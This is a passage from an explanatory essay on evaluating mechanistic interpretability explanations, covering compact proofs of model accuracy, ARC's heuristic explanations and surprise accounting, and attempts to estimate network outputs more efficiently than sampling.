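Suppose a researcher could make the account of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 exactly right by adding a correction that takes 20 bits to state. The correction saves 0.078 bits (0.054 nats) per answer. That is about 8 bits over 100 answers, which is too little to justify adding it, but about 78 bits over 1,000 answers, which is enough. How closely an account should match the model therefore depends partly on how much data it has to explain.

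Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs. Compact proofs do best overall. Circuits do well on accuracy but badly on unification, since researchers usually study them one at a time. The ratings are the pair's own judgements, based on their own rubric. Applying the criteria numerically to a large model would require an agreed measure of simplicity, which they say the field lacks.

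The virtues don't always single out one explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that A and B in its tiny network are exactly alike, so no general preference could favour one over the other.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof tests an explanation by using it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small models to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Each has a single attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

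There are about 17 million possible inputs, so it is possible to prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. Someone who understands the mechanism can prove a lower bound on accuracy with far less work. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic needed to check it:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | at least 99.92% |
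| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | at least 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of attention and copying | 2 million | at least 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up the parts | 2 million | at least 34.9% |

A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Some of the proofs treat part of the attention calculation as if it depended only on the size of each number. These proofs gave tighter bounds for models where that simplification was more accurate.

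This makes Railton's vague demand for a mechanism somewhat more precise by requiring an explanation to be shorter than checking every case. However, the standard works only for claims about many prompts. We can prove that the invented model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.117 on the bare prompt by running the network once, and an account of the attention head would hardly shorten that proof.

Gross and colleagues also prove bounds only on accuracy, which depends on just the top answer. They say it would take little work to adapt the method to log-loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer.

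The method is hard to scale because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation accounts for Canberra's lead of 2 over Sydney across many differently worded prompts, but ignores ten minor components that each raise or lower the lead by 0.3. The proof has to allow for all ten lowering it, which would put Canberra 1 behind, so we can't prove that the model gets even one prompt right. Gross and colleagues had this problem with three matrices that they simplified separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst combination of errors was so large that the bound became useless.

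Nobody knows how to get informative bounds for large models this way. Trying every input instead is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts of just four tokens.

### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a weaker standard. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes that the parts of a network have no special relationship unless somebody has pointed one out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved this.

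If each of the ten minor components is equally likely to raise or lower Canberra's lead, independently of the others, then Sydney overtakes Canberra only when at least nine of them lower it. This has a probability of 11 in 1,024, so the model should favour Canberra on about 99 per cent of the prompts. A proof could not guarantee any percentage. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of one of the models that find the largest number, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

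The estimate that Sydney overtakes Canberra on 1 per cent of prompts may be wrong. If somebody discovers that the ten components always move together, the estimate rises to about half. A heuristic explanation can therefore fail when new information is found, as Hempel's explanation of why Jones's glands swelled failed when somebody read his medical file. ARC accepts this and hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for relationships like the one among the components.

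ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Each feature of the network that an explanation relies on, and that could equally well have been different, adds 1 bit to the explanation's total. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If we know nothing about the circuit, each output is like a coin toss and takes 1 bit to encode. If we notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, each output takes only 0.415 bits. Two halves of the circuit feed into that last gate. Their NOT gates follow a matching pattern, and wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. These patterns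 make the two halves always output opposite values, so the last gate always receives one TRUE and outputs TRUE.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

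Surprise accounting is a form of elitism, because an explanation does better the more probable it makes the outcome. But it also counts the surprise of the explanation's own assumptions, so a convenient detail improves an explanation only if it removes more surprise than it adds. The surprise an assumption adds depends on a reference class. The OR gate adds 1 bit only if we compare the circuit with others in which AND and OR are equally common, and ARC has no principled way of choosing that class.

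If we do the same calculation for 10,000 answers sampled from the invented model, even the true probabilities leave about 6,400 bits of surprise, because nothing in the network determines the draws. The account that gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 leaves about 780 bits more, which is its KL divergence multiplied by 10,000.

### Trying to beat sampling

ARC has since adopted a more practical test. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that for any network, some explanation lets us estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The estimate must be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Sampling suggests that it always outputs 1. In a mechanistic estimate, we can't assume that other inputs would give similar outputs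 unless something in the structure gives us a reason to expect it.

For trained networks, this has proved difficult even at a tiny scale. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Many of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

- **10 parameters, two numbers.** ARC explained this model with about 40 bits of surprise and correctly estimated that it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied, and thinks that this explanation probably qualifies.
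- **32 parameters, three numbers.** ARC thinks it more or less understands this model, which is right 98.5 per cent of the time.
- **432 parameters, ten numbers.** ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do, but couldn't turn this into a good estimate of the model's accuracy, which is 95.3 per cent.

ARC used the same ideas to build by hand a 22-neuron network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers 99 per cent of the time. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained model's neurons to neurons in this network, so the network shows a good way to do the task but not necessarily how the trained model does it.

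ARC has had more success with random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the averages, correlations and other statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs. They tested this on simple networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the squared error of their best methods was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs.

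*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses random networks like these as controls because they have learned nothing. The default assumption that there is no hidden structure is correct for them but fails for trained networks, and Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random ones. Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described it as surprisingly difficult to match sampling on trained models of this size.

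A large language model adds two problems. According to a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, finding the network's structure may require watching the network during training, because the structure could be hidden in the finished weights. Also, nobody can deduce from the weights what users will ask, so that information has to come from data.

Even a successful explanation of this kind might not help anyone understand the model. ARC allows it to be as large and as hard to read as the network itself, because only an algorithm has to use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people can understand. A safety team could still use an unreadable explanation to estimate how often the model will give a dangerous answer, but a developer who asked why the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.117 would learn nothing from reading it.
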